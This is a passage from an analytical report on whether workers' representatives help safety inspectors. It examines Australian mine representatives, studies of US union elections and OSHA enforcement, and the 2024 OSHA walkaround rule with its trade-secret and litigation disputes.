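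The mismatch is partial. In the second-largest quarter, union mines averaged about 64 full-time equivalents and had nearly a fifth fewer traumatic injuries. At that size, the formula from the earlier study gives between 10 and 11 extra inspection hours. These mines could therefore have had fewer hazards and been searched more thoroughly, though the published results don't show how many citations they received. There is little evidence that inspectors had less to find at the smallest mines, where the extra hours were greatest.

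Large mines may be the more interesting case for accompaniment. Large union mines had no extra inspection hours and about as many citations as large non-union ones, yet fewer of their miners were badly hurt. If fewer injuries mean fewer violations, inspectors at the union mines must have found a larger share of the violations in no more time. A knowledgeable guide could help them do that. But injuries and violations may not rise and fall together. Good training can keep miners from standing under a bad roof even if nobody fixes it, and many citations are for things that rarely injure anyone.

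### Australian representatives with powers of their own

Coal miners in Australia have had safety representatives since the 1870s, and these representatives can do far more than accompany inspectors. *Safeguarding Workers* (Walters, Johnstone and colleagues, 2016) describes the system in Queensland, where the law provided for two levels of representatives. Workers at each mine elected up to two experienced miners as site representatives. The mining union could also appoint, at its own expense, up to three full-time industry representatives, who covered every coal mine in the state.

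Site and industry representatives could both inspect a mine, read its safety documents and order work to stop. A site representative could stop work when there was immediate danger, and an industry representative could do so whenever the risk was unacceptable. If they thought a mine's safety system was inadequate and the managers did nothing about it, they could tell the government inspector, who then had to investigate. The law forbade them to hold up production unnecessarily or to use their powers for any purpose except safety. New South Wales has a similar system. Industry representatives there have an express right to enter a coal mine to accompany a government inspector (Quinlan, Jackson and colleagues, 2026, *Guardians of Mine Safety*).

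These representatives and government inspectors both write inspection reports, so researchers can compare what the two groups look at. Walters and colleagues read 1,165 reports from 19 Queensland mines, about half by government inspectors and most of the rest by industry representatives. They also interviewed 23 current and former representatives and one senior inspector.

The reports give little support to employers' accusations that representatives misused their powers. More than 90% of the representatives' inspections covered at least one potentially fatal hazard, such as fire, rock fall or flooding, about the same share as for government inspectors. Only 5% of the industry representatives' reports mentioned stopping work, usually in one part of the mine, and all but one of the orders cited a potentially fatal risk. Government inspectors stopped work in 2% of their reports, but issued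 other formal notices in 24%, compared with 8% for the representatives. The representatives said they kept closely to safety because companies would punish any step outside it, and one described the power to suspend work as "your final power".

The two groups also looked at somewhat different things. According to Quinlan and colleagues, industry representatives were more likely to report on flooding, fire, rock fall and entrapment, while government inspectors were more likely to report on electrocution. These differences remained after allowing for whether the mine was underground or open-cut. Walters and colleagues report that industry representatives checked a mine's paperwork against miners' actual practice on 12% of their site visits, compared with 4% for government inspectors. Representatives also talked to workers more often than inspectors did.

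This is some evidence that a second person inspecting a mine examines things the first does not. It does not show that detection improves, because a report that mentions rock fall shows only that someone examined the roof, not that the roof was bad or that another inspector had missed a problem. Industry representatives also often came because a site representative had asked for help, so they may have seen mines in a different condition.

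Some miners told representatives things they would not say at work. Site representatives described colleagues who came to their homes in the evening, sometimes because they were afraid to be seen complaining. Contract workers were the most fearful. About 15% of the complaints in the representatives' reports concerned bullying or intimidation over raising safety problems, though many of these came from a single mine. A government inspector visiting for the day is unlikely to hear such things unless someone passes them on.

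Even with these powers, representatives were often absent when the government inspected. Only a third of the 555 reports on government site visits mentioned that a site representative was there. Just over half of the reports from 2009 to 2013 gave no sign that anyone had notified the representative, which the law required. Some mines may not have had a site representative, but the researchers thought this could explain only part of the gap. One representative said that management always notified him on his days off, and that he had not had a conversation with an inspector at the mine in twelve months.

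Those reports could have supported a nearly direct test, because a representative accompanied government inspectors on some visits and not on others. Walters and colleagues did not compare what the inspectors found on each. That comparison could be biased, because managers who tell the representative about a visit may also run safer mines, but it would at least measure the representative's presence instead of union membership.

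The union that pays the industry representatives also funded this study and supplied the inspection reports, though the researchers describe their work as independent. The interviews also leaned towards heavily unionised mines. Ten of the 14 site representatives whom the researchers could match to mines in the sample worked where the union put its membership at 100%. The Institution of Occupational Safety and Health in Britain funded a later project, in which Walters, Wadsworth and colleagues (2018, *Representing miners in arrangements for safety and health in coal mining*) studied five countries and added fieldwork in New South Wales. Walters, Quinlan and Wadsworth (2019, *Representing miners in arrangements for health and safety in coalmines*) used inspection data and interviews from Australia, and again found representatives dealing with serious risks despite hostile relations between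 unions and companies. Much the same group of researchers did all of this work. Others who have studied Queensland's mines, including Neil Gunningham and Darren Sinclair, are more pessimistic and argue that mistrust between managers and union representatives has held back progress on safety.

New South Wales has since treated its metal and coal mines differently, which allows a rough comparison. The state abolished industry representatives in metal mines in 2004, and in 2013 it replaced the site representatives there with the more general kind found in other workplaces. Coal mines kept both. Quinlan and colleagues interviewed 48 miners, representatives and union officials from the two sectors. At the metal mines, none of the representatives could recall being notified of an inspector's visit, and miners described a climate of fear. Interviewees at coal mines described close and constructive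 relations with inspectors, though some miners there were afraid too. The trend in serious injuries was also worse in metal mines. But the mining union commissioned the study as part of a campaign to bring the representatives back, and metal mines differ from coal mines in many other ways. The injury data also begin in 2004, the year the industry representatives were abolished, so they can't show whether metal mines were doing any better before.

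## What close union elections show about OSHA inspections

OSHA inspects workplaces far less often than MSHA inspects mines. *Effects of Union Certification on Workplace-Safety Enforcement* (Sojourner and Yang, 2022) reports that federal and state inspectors carried out about 83,000 inspections in 2014, when the country had 9.1 million private workplaces. At that rate, inspectors would visit an average workplace about once a century.

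The reason for an inspection therefore matters a lot. *Labor Unions and Occupational Safety* (Li, Rohlin and Singleton, 2017) reports that, in OSHA's records since 1972, 56% of inspections were programmed and 18% followed complaints from employees. Most of the rest followed accidents, referrals or earlier inspections. Unions can encourage complaints, so they can change how often inspectors come and what inspectors find, even if no representative accompanies them.

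### Why ordinary comparisons mislead

David Weil, whose thesis covered coal mines, also made an early comparison of union and non-union factories in *Enforcing OSHA* (1991), using data from 1985. OSHA was more likely to inspect the union factories, and representatives joined more of those inspections. Inspectors also cited more violations there and imposed higher penalties. These results are consistent with representatives helping inspectors find hazards, but they could also have occurred if representatives contributed nothing. Like dangerous mines, dangerous factories may attract unions, and they give OSHA more reason to visit and issue citations.

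Morantz (2017) suggests in a research review, *What Unions Do for Regulation*, that inspectors may have been stricter at the union factories, rather than the factories having broken more rules. Citations alone can't show which explanation is right, and in construction the pattern is reversed. *The Impact of Unions on Construction Worksite Health and Safety* (Manzo, Jekot and Bruno, 2021) used more than 37,000 inspections from 2019. It found that union sites were 19% less likely to receive a citation and had 34% fewer violations per inspection, according to Safety+Health's *Report links construction unions to safer worksites*. This may be because union building sites are safer.

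A union may also use its legal rights to pressure an employer during bargaining or a strike, as Weil notes in *Individual Rights and Collective Agents* (2004). The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked at OSHA inspections from 1994 to 1998 and found that about 68% of those at workplaces with labour unrest followed complaints, deaths or catastrophes, compared with 27% of all inspections. Real hazards can cause unrest, so this doesn't prove that the complaints were tactical.

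Some complaints were probably tactical. In California, the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that 36% of complaint inspections at unionised companies found no violations, compared with 27% at other companies. The telephone company Pacific Bell had received more than 260 complaint inspections since 1989. Two-thirds found nothing wrong, and more than half of the cases arose during contract talks. Tactical complaints would lower the number of violations per inspection at union sites, however good the representatives were at spotting hazards.

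### Comparing narrow wins with narrow losses

Sojourner and Yang tried to avoid these problems by looking at union elections. The National Labor Relations Board, a federal agency, holds a secret ballot, and the union needs a majority. A workplace where 51% voted for the union is probably much like one where 49% did, but only the first gets a certified union, which the employer must bargain with. If chance decides which side of 50% the vote falls on, comparing narrow wins with narrow losses is a bit like a randomised trial.

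Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. In simplified form, the equation is:

outcome = τ × win + f(vote share) + controls + error

"Win" is 1 if the union won and 0 if it lost. f is a straight line on each side of 50%, which allows for gradual differences between workplaces with weak and strong union support. The remaining jump at 50% is τ, the estimated effect of winning. The controls include each workplace's size, industry, and record of inspections, violations and injuries before the election.

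Sojourner and Yang linked union elections from 1985 to 2009 to OSHA records up to 2011. They left out elections with fewer than 20 votes, workplaces that had held another election in the previous five years, and workplaces where they could find an earlier union win. This left 31,052 workplaces, with an average of 107 eligible voters. The union won 44% of the elections.

Most of the main estimates use the 13,830 workplaces where the union got between 35% and 65% of the vote. That is a fairly wide range for a close election, so the results depend partly on the fitted lines. Also, only about half of the unions that win an election sign a first contract, so a win does not always lead to an established union.

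### What changed after a union won

The table shows the estimated effects of a union election win. Violations and penalties are in ordinary units, converted from Sojourner and Yang's indexes using their conversion rates.

| Outcome after the election | Estimated effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections a year per 1,000 workplaces | 7.2 more | 0.6 to 13.9 more |
| Share of inspections a union representative attended | 7.1 percentage points higher | 5.3 to 8.9 points higher |
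| Violations a year per 100 workplaces | 2.2 more | 0.3 to 4.1 more |
| Penalties a year per workplace | $139 more | about zero to $280 more |

The workplaces averaged about 30 inspections a year per 1,000, so a union win raised the rate by roughly a quarter.

The effect on attendance is the clearest, but the 7.1 points cover all the workplaces, including the 74% that OSHA had no record of inspecting, where Sojourner and Yang counted attendance as zero. To estimate the effect where an inspection took place, they multiplied by 3.8 (1 divided by 0.26) and got about 27 percentage points. This estimate is rough, because some of the other 26% had inspections only before the election, which pushes it down, and OSHA may have inspected more of the unionised workplaces, which would push it up. Even so, a union win clearly made it much more likely that a representative would attend.

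Weil's explanation for this is that a worker who uses a legal right, such as the right to accompany an inspector, risks retaliation from the employer, while everyone at the workplace shares the benefit. Individual workers will therefore use such rights less than would be best for the group. A union can consider the benefit to everyone, learn the rules once for all its members, and protect people who speak up.

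Sojourner and Yang report that union representatives attended an average of 2% of inspections before the elections, and take this as evidence that workers rarely use the right without a union. But the average appears to count workplaces without inspections as zeros, so the share of actual inspections was probably several times higher. The measure also covers union representatives, so it may miss non-union workers who accompanied the inspector.

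A union's election win made almost no difference to the share of inspections that found any violation (an estimated rise of 0.04 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.85). If representatives helped, they did so mainly in inspections that would have found a violation anyway.

There is weak evidence that union wins raised the violation index by more than the increase in inspections would explain. When Sojourner and Yang held the inspection rate constant, the estimated effect of a win fell from 7.9% to 5.0% of a standard deviation. The p-value was 0.076, so if winning had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in 13. The index combines serious, wilful and repeated violations, so a rise could mean either more violations or more severe ones.

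Adjusting for the inspection rate also creates a problem, because the election partly determines that rate. Two workplaces may each have had one inspection, one because the union complained and the other because someone was badly hurt. They may have had very different hazards even if they were alike on election day.

### Programmed inspections are a better test

When a union complains about a broken guard, the inspector knows about the guard before arriving, so a citation for it is weak evidence that the representative on the tour helped. Programmed inspections largely avoid this problem because OSHA schedules them centrally, based on factors such as industry. A union win should therefore change who attends these inspections without changing how often they happen. Sojourner and Yang analysed complaint and programmed inspections separately.

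| Effect of a union win | Programmed inspections | Complaint inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections a year per 1,000 workplaces | 0.3 fewer (not significant) | 7.4 more |
| Attendance, counting workplaces without inspections as zero | 3.0 points higher | 6.4 points higher |
| Violation index, in standard deviations | 4.4% higher (not significant) | 8.6% higher (significant only at the 10% level) |
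| Penalty index, in standard deviations | 9.5% higher (significant only at the 10% level) | 6.6% higher |

As expected, all the extra inspections came from complaints, while attendance rose for both complaint and programmed inspections. The estimated rise in violations during programmed inspections had a standard error of 4.1% of a standard deviation, almost as large as the estimate itself. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 4% of a standard deviation to a rise of about 12%. This range is too wide to show whether representatives helped.

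Sojourner and Yang treat the violation and penalty results together as weak evidence that a representative's presence makes enforcement more intense. The penalty result is stronger, but it may have little to do with finding hazards. The penalty index combines initial fines with fines after any later changes, so it could rise because a union opposed reductions after the visit. Morantz likewise found higher fines at union coal mines without a clear increase in citations.

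Higher fines could still make workplaces safer. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* cites studies in which enforcement worked better with high penalties than with low ones. That benefit would come from a union's involvement in enforcement rather than from helping an inspector see more.

Even programmed inspections are an imperfect test. From the late 1990s, OSHA aimed some of them at workplaces that reported high injury rates, and a union may affect how many injuries an employer reports. This probably mattered little, since the rate of programmed inspections hardly changed after union wins. A bigger problem is that an inspector may arrive years after the election, when the union has had time to change the workplace itself.

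### Why dividing the results doesn't work

Dividing the rise in violations by the rise in attendance may not reliably show what a representative contributes. Suppose a union win leads to 27 more attended inspections and 10 more violations for every 100 inspections (the 10 is invented). Dividing 10 by 27 gives about 0.37 extra violations for each additional attended inspection.

If 6 of those 10 violations came to light because workers made better complaints, the representatives account for only 4, or 0.15 per attended inspection. If the union instead persuaded managers to fix hazards that would have led to 10 other citations, the representatives must have helped find 20 violations, or 0.74 per attended inspection, to produce the net rise of 10. The same totals are compatible with all three answers, so the division is valid only if a union affects violations solely through attendance.

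That is very unlikely. Morantz describes unionism as a "bundle" of treatments, and safety committees alone can affect enforcement. Oregon made these committees mandatory in 1991. Weil (1999) studied inspection records from the state in *Are Mandated Health and Safety Committees Substitutes for or Supplements to Labor Unions?* and found that the committees widened the gap in OSHA enforcement between union and non-union workplaces.

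The results by vote margin also cast doubt on whether attendance explains the extra violations. Inspections, violations and penalties rose mainly at workplaces where the union won with between 50% and 55% of the vote. Attendance was also higher where unions won by more, but enforcement did not rise similarly there. If a representative's presence were enough to increase citations, they should also have risen after larger wins.

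Sojourner and Yang think the spike is unlikely to be due to chance. They suggest that unions with narrow majorities may rely on OSHA complaints and push for tougher citations, while stronger unions have other ways to get hazards fixed. Strong unions may also have made their workplaces safer, which would hide any improvement in detection, but this is a guess because nobody measured the hazards.

A more direct comparison may be possible, since OSHA's data already show whether a union representative attended. Researchers could compare programmed inspections at the same unionised workplace with and without a representative, but they would need to know why the representative was missing. The comparison would be fairer if the representative was ill that day than if they stayed away because the workplace seemed safe.

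### Were the close elections really decided by chance?

The method is also most open to doubt for narrow wins. If neither side can control a close result, the number of elections should change smoothly as the union's vote share passes 50%. Instead, Sojourner and Yang found a sharp break there (t = 4.14), far larger than chance would normally produce. Earlier research by Brigham Frandsen suggests this happens partly because employers and unions use legal challenges to change the final count after very close votes.

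This matters if workplaces where the company wins those challenges differ in other ways from workplaces where the union wins them. For example, a company with good lawyers might be better at defeating both unions and OSHA citations. Workplaces where the union lost would then have fewer citations even if unions had no effect on inspections.

Sojourner and Yang found that, before the elections, workplaces on either side of the threshold had similar records of inspections, violations and penalties. The results changed little when they controlled for those records or when they left out the very closest elections. These checks are reassuring about the factors they cover, but workplaces could still have differed in ways that neither set of records shows, such as the quality of the company's lawyers.

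As a partial comparison, Li and colleagues studied manufacturing elections from 1999 to 2010 and found no substantial bunching of vote shares around 50%. They also found little sign that union wins led to more complaint inspections than losses did. They followed 997 manufacturers for five years before and after an election. Where the union won, the share with a complaint inspection fell from 9.2% in the year before the election to 4.2% in the year after. Where it lost, the share fell from 6.1% to 4.1%. Their estimates for later years show no lasting increase where the union won.

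This doesn't necessarily contradict Sojourner and Yang, who covered every private industry and followed workplaces for an average of 16.5 years after the election. The manufacturing sample is also much smaller, and these figures include lopsided elections as well as close ones. Still, this is a reason not to treat the extra 7.2 inspections per 1,000 workplaces as settled.

Li and colleagues give two explanations for the rise and fall in complaints. Worsening conditions may have led workers both to complain and to want a union, and employers may then have improved safety. Or workers may have used complaints to put pressure on employers during the campaign. They favour the first explanation, partly because citations rose along with complaints, which suggests that many complaints were justified.

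### Accident rates

If representatives help inspectors find more hazards, and employers then fix them, accidents should eventually fall. Sojourner and Yang could not test this well. Their injury data came only from OSHA's investigations of deaths and catastrophes, which covered about a quarter to a third of the deaths in the official national count for 1992 to 2011. They estimated that injuries rose after union wins, but the estimate was not statistically significant, and they put little trust in it.

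Li and colleagues used better data, from an OSHA survey of employers' own injury records. They counted cases in which someone needed time off, lighter duties or a different job. In the five years after an election, such cases fell from 8.8 to 5.7 per 100 full-time workers where the union won, and from 8.1 to 5.5 where it lost. They concluded that the threat of a union was enough to make employers improve safety. But they had no comparison group of workplaces without elections, so the fall may partly reflect a general decline in injuries.

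Sojourner and Yang cite a 2018 version of this research as finding that unions had no effect on accident rates. The published version, *Labor Unions and Workplace Safety* (Li, Rohlin and Singleton, 2022), is a little more favourable to unions. Li, Rohlin and Singleton compared narrow wins with narrow losses and found no detectable effect on the average accident rate. But in the range below two cases per 100 full-time workers a year, unionisation shifted accident rates downward, most clearly in manufacturing and in larger groups of workers. The results were inconclusive for workplaces with high accident rates, where an inspector would probably have the most to find.

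The lack of an effect on the average accident rate is only weak evidence against accompaniment. As at the coal mines, fuller reporting could hide a real fall in accidents. The workplaces that Sojourner and Yang studied also had an inspection only about once every 33 years, so even a representative who doubled the number of hazards an inspector found might barely change the rate.

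## The 2024 OSHA rule on outside representatives and the trade secret dispute

A union that wins an election has a recognised role at a workplace, but most private workplaces in the United States have no union. Many employers object strongly when workers at non-union workplaces bring in an outsider to accompany an OSHA inspector. OSHA has allowed this in some form since 1971, but its guidance on who qualifies has changed, and business groups are now asking a federal court in Texas to strike down its 2024 rule.

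### From the 1970 Act to the 2024 rule

Section 8(e) of the 1970 Act, which created the walkaround right, does not specify whether the workers' representative has to work at the site. An amendment by Senator William Saxbe added the words "for the purpose of aiding such inspection" and made the right subject to regulations from the Secretary of Labor. It also required inspectors to consult a reasonable number of workers where there was no representative. The amendment was partly meant to keep the Secretary out of disputes over union organising, but it hasn't done that very well.

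OSHA's first regulation, in 1971, was narrower than the Act. It required the workers' representative to be an employee, but let the inspector admit an outsider, "such as an industrial hygienist or a safety engineer", for good cause. (Industrial hygienists measure and control exposure to hazards like dust and chemicals.) According to OSHA's *Worker Walkaround Representative Designation Process* (2024), which contains the new rule and the agency's replies to commenters, inspectors never limited the exception to those two professions.

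In 2013 a safety specialist at the United Steelworkers asked OSHA whether workers without a union contract could choose someone from a union or a community group to represent them during an inspection. OSHA wrote back that they could, as long as the inspector thought the person would help. The National Federation of Independent Business, a small-business lobby, sued over the letter in 2016. The next year a federal district court in Texas held that the letter "flatly contradicts" the 1971 regulation, and that OSHA had to ask for public comment before making such a change. But the court found OSHA's reading of the Act itself "persuasive and valid", because section 8(e) requires workers to authorise their representative but doesn't require that person to be a coworker.

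OSHA withdrew the letter in April 2017 and took until August 2023 to propose a new regulation. It received 11,529 comments, and the final rule took effect on 31 May 2024.

### The test for outsiders

The rule lets workers choose either a fellow employee or an outsider, but the inspector must find "good cause" to think an outsider is "reasonably necessary". OSHA treats the two phrases as a single test, which is fairly easy to meet because it is enough that the person will make "a positive contribution". OSHA removed the old examples of the hygienist and the engineer because it wanted inspectors to consider how a person could help, not that person's profession.

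The inspector applies the test during the visit, asking the workers and their proposed representative how that person would help. Employers complained that this made the decision depend on one official's opinion, and some wanted fixed criteria. OSHA refused to set any, saying the answer depends on the inspection. It expects officials of a union that already represents the workers to pass in most cases, but the rule doesn't guarantee it.

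OSHA admitted that testing only the outsiders chosen by workers treats workers and employers unequally. It argued that outsiders the employer did not invite raise property and privacy concerns that invited outsiders do not.

Once admitted, representatives may attend the conferences before and after the tour, ask clarifying questions and point out hazards in plain view, but they must stay with the inspector and may not search on their own. They may look at records about machines or work processes only if the inspector thinks it would help. The inspector interviews workers in private unless a worker asks for the representative to be there, which partly answers the worry that workers will say less in front of a third person.

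### What the commenters described

The lead plant in Massachusetts, where workers showed the inspector the contamination once a Spanish speaker came along, is one of several accounts in the rulemaking record of getting workers to talk. OSHA described a case in which workers removing asbestos, many of whom were not fluent in English, chose a community organisation's lawyer and a former employee to represent them. OSHA found that the two clearly identified safety problems during the tour, and that their presence let the inspector interview many more workers than would otherwise have been likely. In another Massachusetts case, an investigation of a death, workers chose a leader from a local workers' centre as their representative and pointed out the dangerous areas. The AFL-CIO described immigrant workers who were afraid to speak to an inspector until a religious leader they knew came to interpret.

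Other outsiders brought technical knowledge. At a site with several employers, non-union workers chose a union agent who already represented other people there. The agent's explanation of the site's respirator procedures revealed violations of OSHA's respirator and record-keeping rules. A former safety director of a public employees' union had advised inspectors on violence against health workers and on bloodborne infections when neither hazard was well known, and had told them how similar workplaces dealt with both.

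Some of the help did not require a tour. After a fatal explosion at a plant where the Steelworkers represented the workers, the area was at first closed to almost everyone except OSHA. The union's specialist helped the inspectors decide whom to interview and which documents to request.

The respirator case is the best evidence on detection, because the agent's information led to the discovery of specific violations. But the inspector might have asked for the respirator procedures anyway. In the case of the mechanic who died in a flash fire, the Steelworkers reported that the inspector had confirmed their specialist made the inspection more thorough. The inspector was best placed to judge this, but the account comes second-hand from the union.

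All of these accounts come from OSHA or the rule's supporters, and neither had a reason to describe visits where an outsider contributed nothing. The accounts are good evidence that outsiders sometimes help, but weak evidence of how often they do. Evidence that outsiders sometimes help may have been enough for OSHA, since the inspector decides case by case whether to allow one. Business groups complained that the agency had no evidence the rule would improve inspections, and the studies of union elections would have provided little.

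A California case in the record supports both sides. According to Worksafe, a workers' advocacy group, a state inspector missed areas where cleaners were exposed to infected blood, as well as a garbage compactor with a serious mechanical fault, because the employer hid them. Worksafe then sent the agency photographs and videos. Someone who knew the building could have led the inspector to the compactor. But Worksafe reported these hazards without accompanying the inspector, and the Pacific Legal Foundation, which litigates for property rights, asked why outsiders couldn't always do their work off the premises. OSHA replied that conditions change after a visit, that workers leave or forget, and that a worker who has been reassured beforehand may still be intimidated when the inspector arrives. This is a reasonable case for bringing someone to support frightened workers, but a weaker one for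 bringing a technical expert, who could give much of their advice by phone.

### Property and warrants

The business groups' most serious legal argument is about the right to keep people off private property. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California regulation that let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. It held that the state had taken the owners' property without paying for it. The Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, told OSHA that admitting outside representatives would also take property without payment. OSHA replied that the farm organisers had a right to enter on their own to recruit, while a walkaround representative can enter only with an inspector and only to help with the inspection. The Court had also said in *Cedar Point* that a reasonable government search does not count as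 taking property.

An outsider's presence may affect whether a search is reasonable. In *Wilson v. Layne* (1999), the Supreme Court held that police had violated the Constitution by bringing journalists into a home, because the journalists were there for their own purposes. A coalition of employers argued that a union organiser or a plaintiffs' lawyer would similarly join an inspection for their own purposes. OSHA cited cases in which courts had found searches involving outsiders reasonable, including one in which telephone company employees helped police identify the company's equipment.

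OSHA's defence therefore depends on outsiders being there to help, and it uses the good cause test to ensure that they are. This is awkward because OSHA made the test easy to meet and refused to define it more closely. If inspectors approve anyone the workers name, the employers' comparison with the journalists becomes much stronger.

Unlike a mine operator, an employer who objects to a particular outsider can refuse to let them in without receiving a citation, because OSHA needs either the employer's consent or a warrant to inspect. If the inspector still thinks the outsider is needed, OSHA applies for a warrant and a judge decides whether the search would be reasonable. Caterpillar refused entry when a striking employee was due to accompany an inspector. The Seventh Circuit ruled against the company in 1995, and the judges thought OSHA's existing safeguards protected employers well enough.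 This process is fairer to employers than an immediate citation, but it delays the inspection and gives the company time to tidy up the site.

### Organisers, lawyers and rivals

Business groups also doubt that outsiders will come for safety reasons. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's summary of its lawsuit, *Chamber v. OSHA* (2024), states that some union organisers have publicly admitted wanting the rule for access to non-union workplaces, and that one union called it "potentially huge!" Representative Virginia Foxx told OSHA that unions had "weaponized" inspections after the 2013 letter, and cited four inspections in which someone affiliated with a union had accompanied the inspector. Other commenters thought that workers who saw a union official with a government inspector would assume the government supported the union.

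OSHA answered that its inspectors must stay neutral in labour disputes and tell representatives not to discuss unrelated matters with workers. It also rejected the argument that a union needs majority support before it can send someone, reasoning that accompanying an inspector isn't collective bargaining. The appeals courts had reached a similar conclusion about mine inspections.

These replies deal with recruiting during the tour, but a union can still win support by finding a dangerous machine, as at Kerr-McGee's mine. It is hard to see how any rule could prevent this without also keeping out people who are good at finding them. Employers who oppose unions have a legitimate complaint about this, though their workers get a better inspection.

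Lawyers looking for evidence or clients are a harder case. OSHA doesn't exclude lawyers, and one of the two representatives in its asbestos example was a lawyer. A lawyer looking for evidence of negligence will often examine the same things the inspector should, so the inspector may have no reason to object.

OSHA thought it "highly improbable" that a competitor would join an inspection, because the workers would have to choose the competitor and the inspector would have to agree. This is probably right about competitors who are open about who they are. A consultant who also works for a competitor would be harder to spot, and OSHA rejected calls for a formal procedure to check outsiders' qualifications.

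Employers also worried about who would be responsible if something went wrong. Manufacturers warned that untrained visitors could hurt themselves or others, and the American Chemistry Council said outsiders might not have had the background checks that some chemical sites require. OSHA replied that outsiders must generally follow the same safety and access rules as other visitors, as long as the employer doesn't use those rules to keep them out. The National Retail Federation wanted employers to be able to sue the Secretary of Labor for damages if a representative obtained their trade secrets. OSHA considered its existing protections sufficient, and the rule gives employers no such right.

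### Trade secret areas

In many factories, the production process is itself a trade secret, so anyone who tours the factory may learn it. ARTBA, the road builders' trade association, raised a similar worry about building sites. The International Foodservice Distributors Association listed a warehouse's layout, staffing and large equipment as things a company can't easily hide from a visitor.

The main protection for trade secrets is 29 CFR 1903.9, an older regulation that OSHA left unchanged in 2024. The employer can identify any area that contains or might reveal a trade secret, and the inspector accepts this unless they have a clear reason to question it. Under paragraph (d), the employer can require that the workers' representative in that area be an employee who works there or whom the employer has authorised to enter. If there is no such person, the inspector consults a reasonable number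 of employees who work in the area.

Suppose the workers at a paint factory choose a hygienist from a union's headquarters, and the company says that seeing its mixing room would reveal a secret formula. The hygienist can tour the rest of the factory but has to wait outside the mixing room. A worker who mixes the paint goes in with the inspector instead. If none of those workers is willing, the inspector goes in with the manager and talks to some of them about safety.

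The company cannot use the secret to keep the inspector out, and the people who mix the paint already know the secret. The rule therefore protects it with little loss to the inspection if the representative's main contribution is knowledge of the site. The inspection loses much more if the workers wanted an outsider because they were afraid of the manager, or because nobody at the factory understood solvent fumes. The mixers may be too frightened to volunteer, which would leave the manager as the only representative in the room. The hygienist could still brief the inspector beforehand and suggest what to measure, but would not see problems in the room, such as a hole in the ventilation hood.

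Employers can also claim that much of a site is a trade secret. The Act borrows its definition of a trade secret from a criminal statute that covers "processes, operations, style of work, or apparatus", along with various kinds of financial information. This could include much of what the food distributors wanted to hide and most of a factory floor, and an inspector who knows little about the industry will rarely have a clear reason to disagree. OSHA told employers that these protections were sufficient but did not discuss how marking a whole site as secret would limit the workers' choice of representative. The protections work best when the secrets and the worst hazards are in different places.

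### What a representative may repeat afterwards

OSHA's reply is weakest on what happens after the visit. The Utility Line Clearance Safety Partnership pointed out that OSHA may not disclose a company's trade secrets, but that nothing in the rule stops a representative from doing so. Another commenter suggested requiring representatives to keep what they learn confidential and share it only with the inspector. OSHA declined to add such a duty because it considered a representative's conduct outside the inspection beyond the scope of the rule.

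A broad duty of silence could prevent representatives from telling workers what the inspector had found, which would make them of little use to the workers, and could stop someone from warning the public about a danger. A narrower promise covering only trade secrets, like the one the mine commissioners cited in *Emery*, would have avoided both problems. Without such a promise, an employer who fails to mark an area, or whose secret is visible from the corridor, has to rely on whatever protection general trade secret law provides.

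Commenters who raised trade secret objections warned of what a competitor or a hostile visitor could do, and OSHA's summary of their comments contains no example of a representative who had leaked a secret. This is mildly reassuring, since unions had been sending specialists on inspections for years and companies had a strong incentive to mention any leak. But outsiders were probably uncommon at non-union companies, and a company that loses a secret may never learn how.

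The inspector's power to remove a representative gives trade secrets only limited protection. Under 29 CFR 1903.8(d), an inspector can exclude anyone whose conduct "interferes with a fair and orderly inspection", and OSHA's manual defines interference to include any activity not directly related to the inspection. So an inspector can remove a representative who hands out union cards, argues with the manager or wanders off. But the inspector can't see a representative memorising the layout of a production line, and the representative would still know the layout after being removed.

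### The lawsuit

The Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued on 21 May 2024, ten days before the rule took effect. The plaintiffs include the National Association of Manufacturers, the National Retail Federation and the National Federation of Independent Business, which had won the 2017 case. Hotel owners, bakers and food distributors joined the Coalition for a Democratic Workplace (2024) in asking to file a supporting brief. The plaintiffs argue that the Act does not authorise the rule and that OSHA adopted it arbitrarily. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce exaggerates when it claims that OSHA has removed "any meaningful restrictions" on outsiders, because OSHA kept the good cause test, as the Chamber had urged in its comments. The Chamber argues more convincingly that the test may not exclude many people.

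Both sides asked the court to decide the case without a trial. The government defended the rule in July 2024 and again that October, in OSHA's *Defendants' Reply in Support of Their Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The Chamber still listed the case as pending in July 2026, nearly two years after those arguments were complete.

The 2017 ruling helps OSHA because a judge who otherwise ruled against the agency accepted its reading of section 8(e). But that ruling doesn't bind the court now hearing the case, and in June 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that judges should no longer defer to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes. OSHA can reply that Congress expressly made the walkaround right subject to the Secretary's regulations, which gives the agency some discretion.

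The Fifth Circuit, which would hear an appeal, has also just ruled against OSHA on a different part of the same Act. It held in July 2026 that OSHA had no authority to make employers record mental illnesses caused by work, according to Haynes Boone's *Fifth Circuit Strikes Down OSHA Mental Health Recordkeeping Rule* (2026). In September the Secretary of Labor asked the judges to withdraw the part of their decision that struck down the rule itself. The Secretary argued that anyone who wants to overturn a rule must first go to a federal district court, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Fifth Circuit Vacates OSHA Rule Requiring Employers to Record Work-Related Mental Illnesses* (2026). The Chamber did go to a district court first, so the same argument would not save the walkaround rule.

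If the plaintiffs win, the 1971 wording would probably return. Inspectors could still admit some outsiders for good cause, but employers would have a stronger argument for admitting only technical experts.

### The present administration and the states

The Trump administration has not embraced the rule or moved to repeal it. In April 2025, a lawyer quoted in *OSHA Deregulation Will Likely Target Pending and Final Rules* (Smith, 2025) expected the government to stop defending it in court. *OSHA Regulatory Agenda 2026* (Orr & Reno, 2026) lists the 30 OSHA items on the July 2026 federal regulatory agenda, including those OSHA does not expect to act on for a year, and the walkaround rule is not among them. The rule therefore remained in force, but officials who dislike it could discourage its use without repealing it, because each inspector decides what counts as good cause.

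Some states run their own workplace safety agencies under OSHA-approved plans, and their rules must be at least as effective as the federal ones. Pillsbury's *Cal/OSHA Inspection Walkaround Rule* (2026) notes that these states have six months to match a new federal standard. California missed this deadline and did not propose its own walkaround rule until February 2026. After a hearing in April, the state agency, Cal/OSHA, revised the proposal and took further comments until 16 July.

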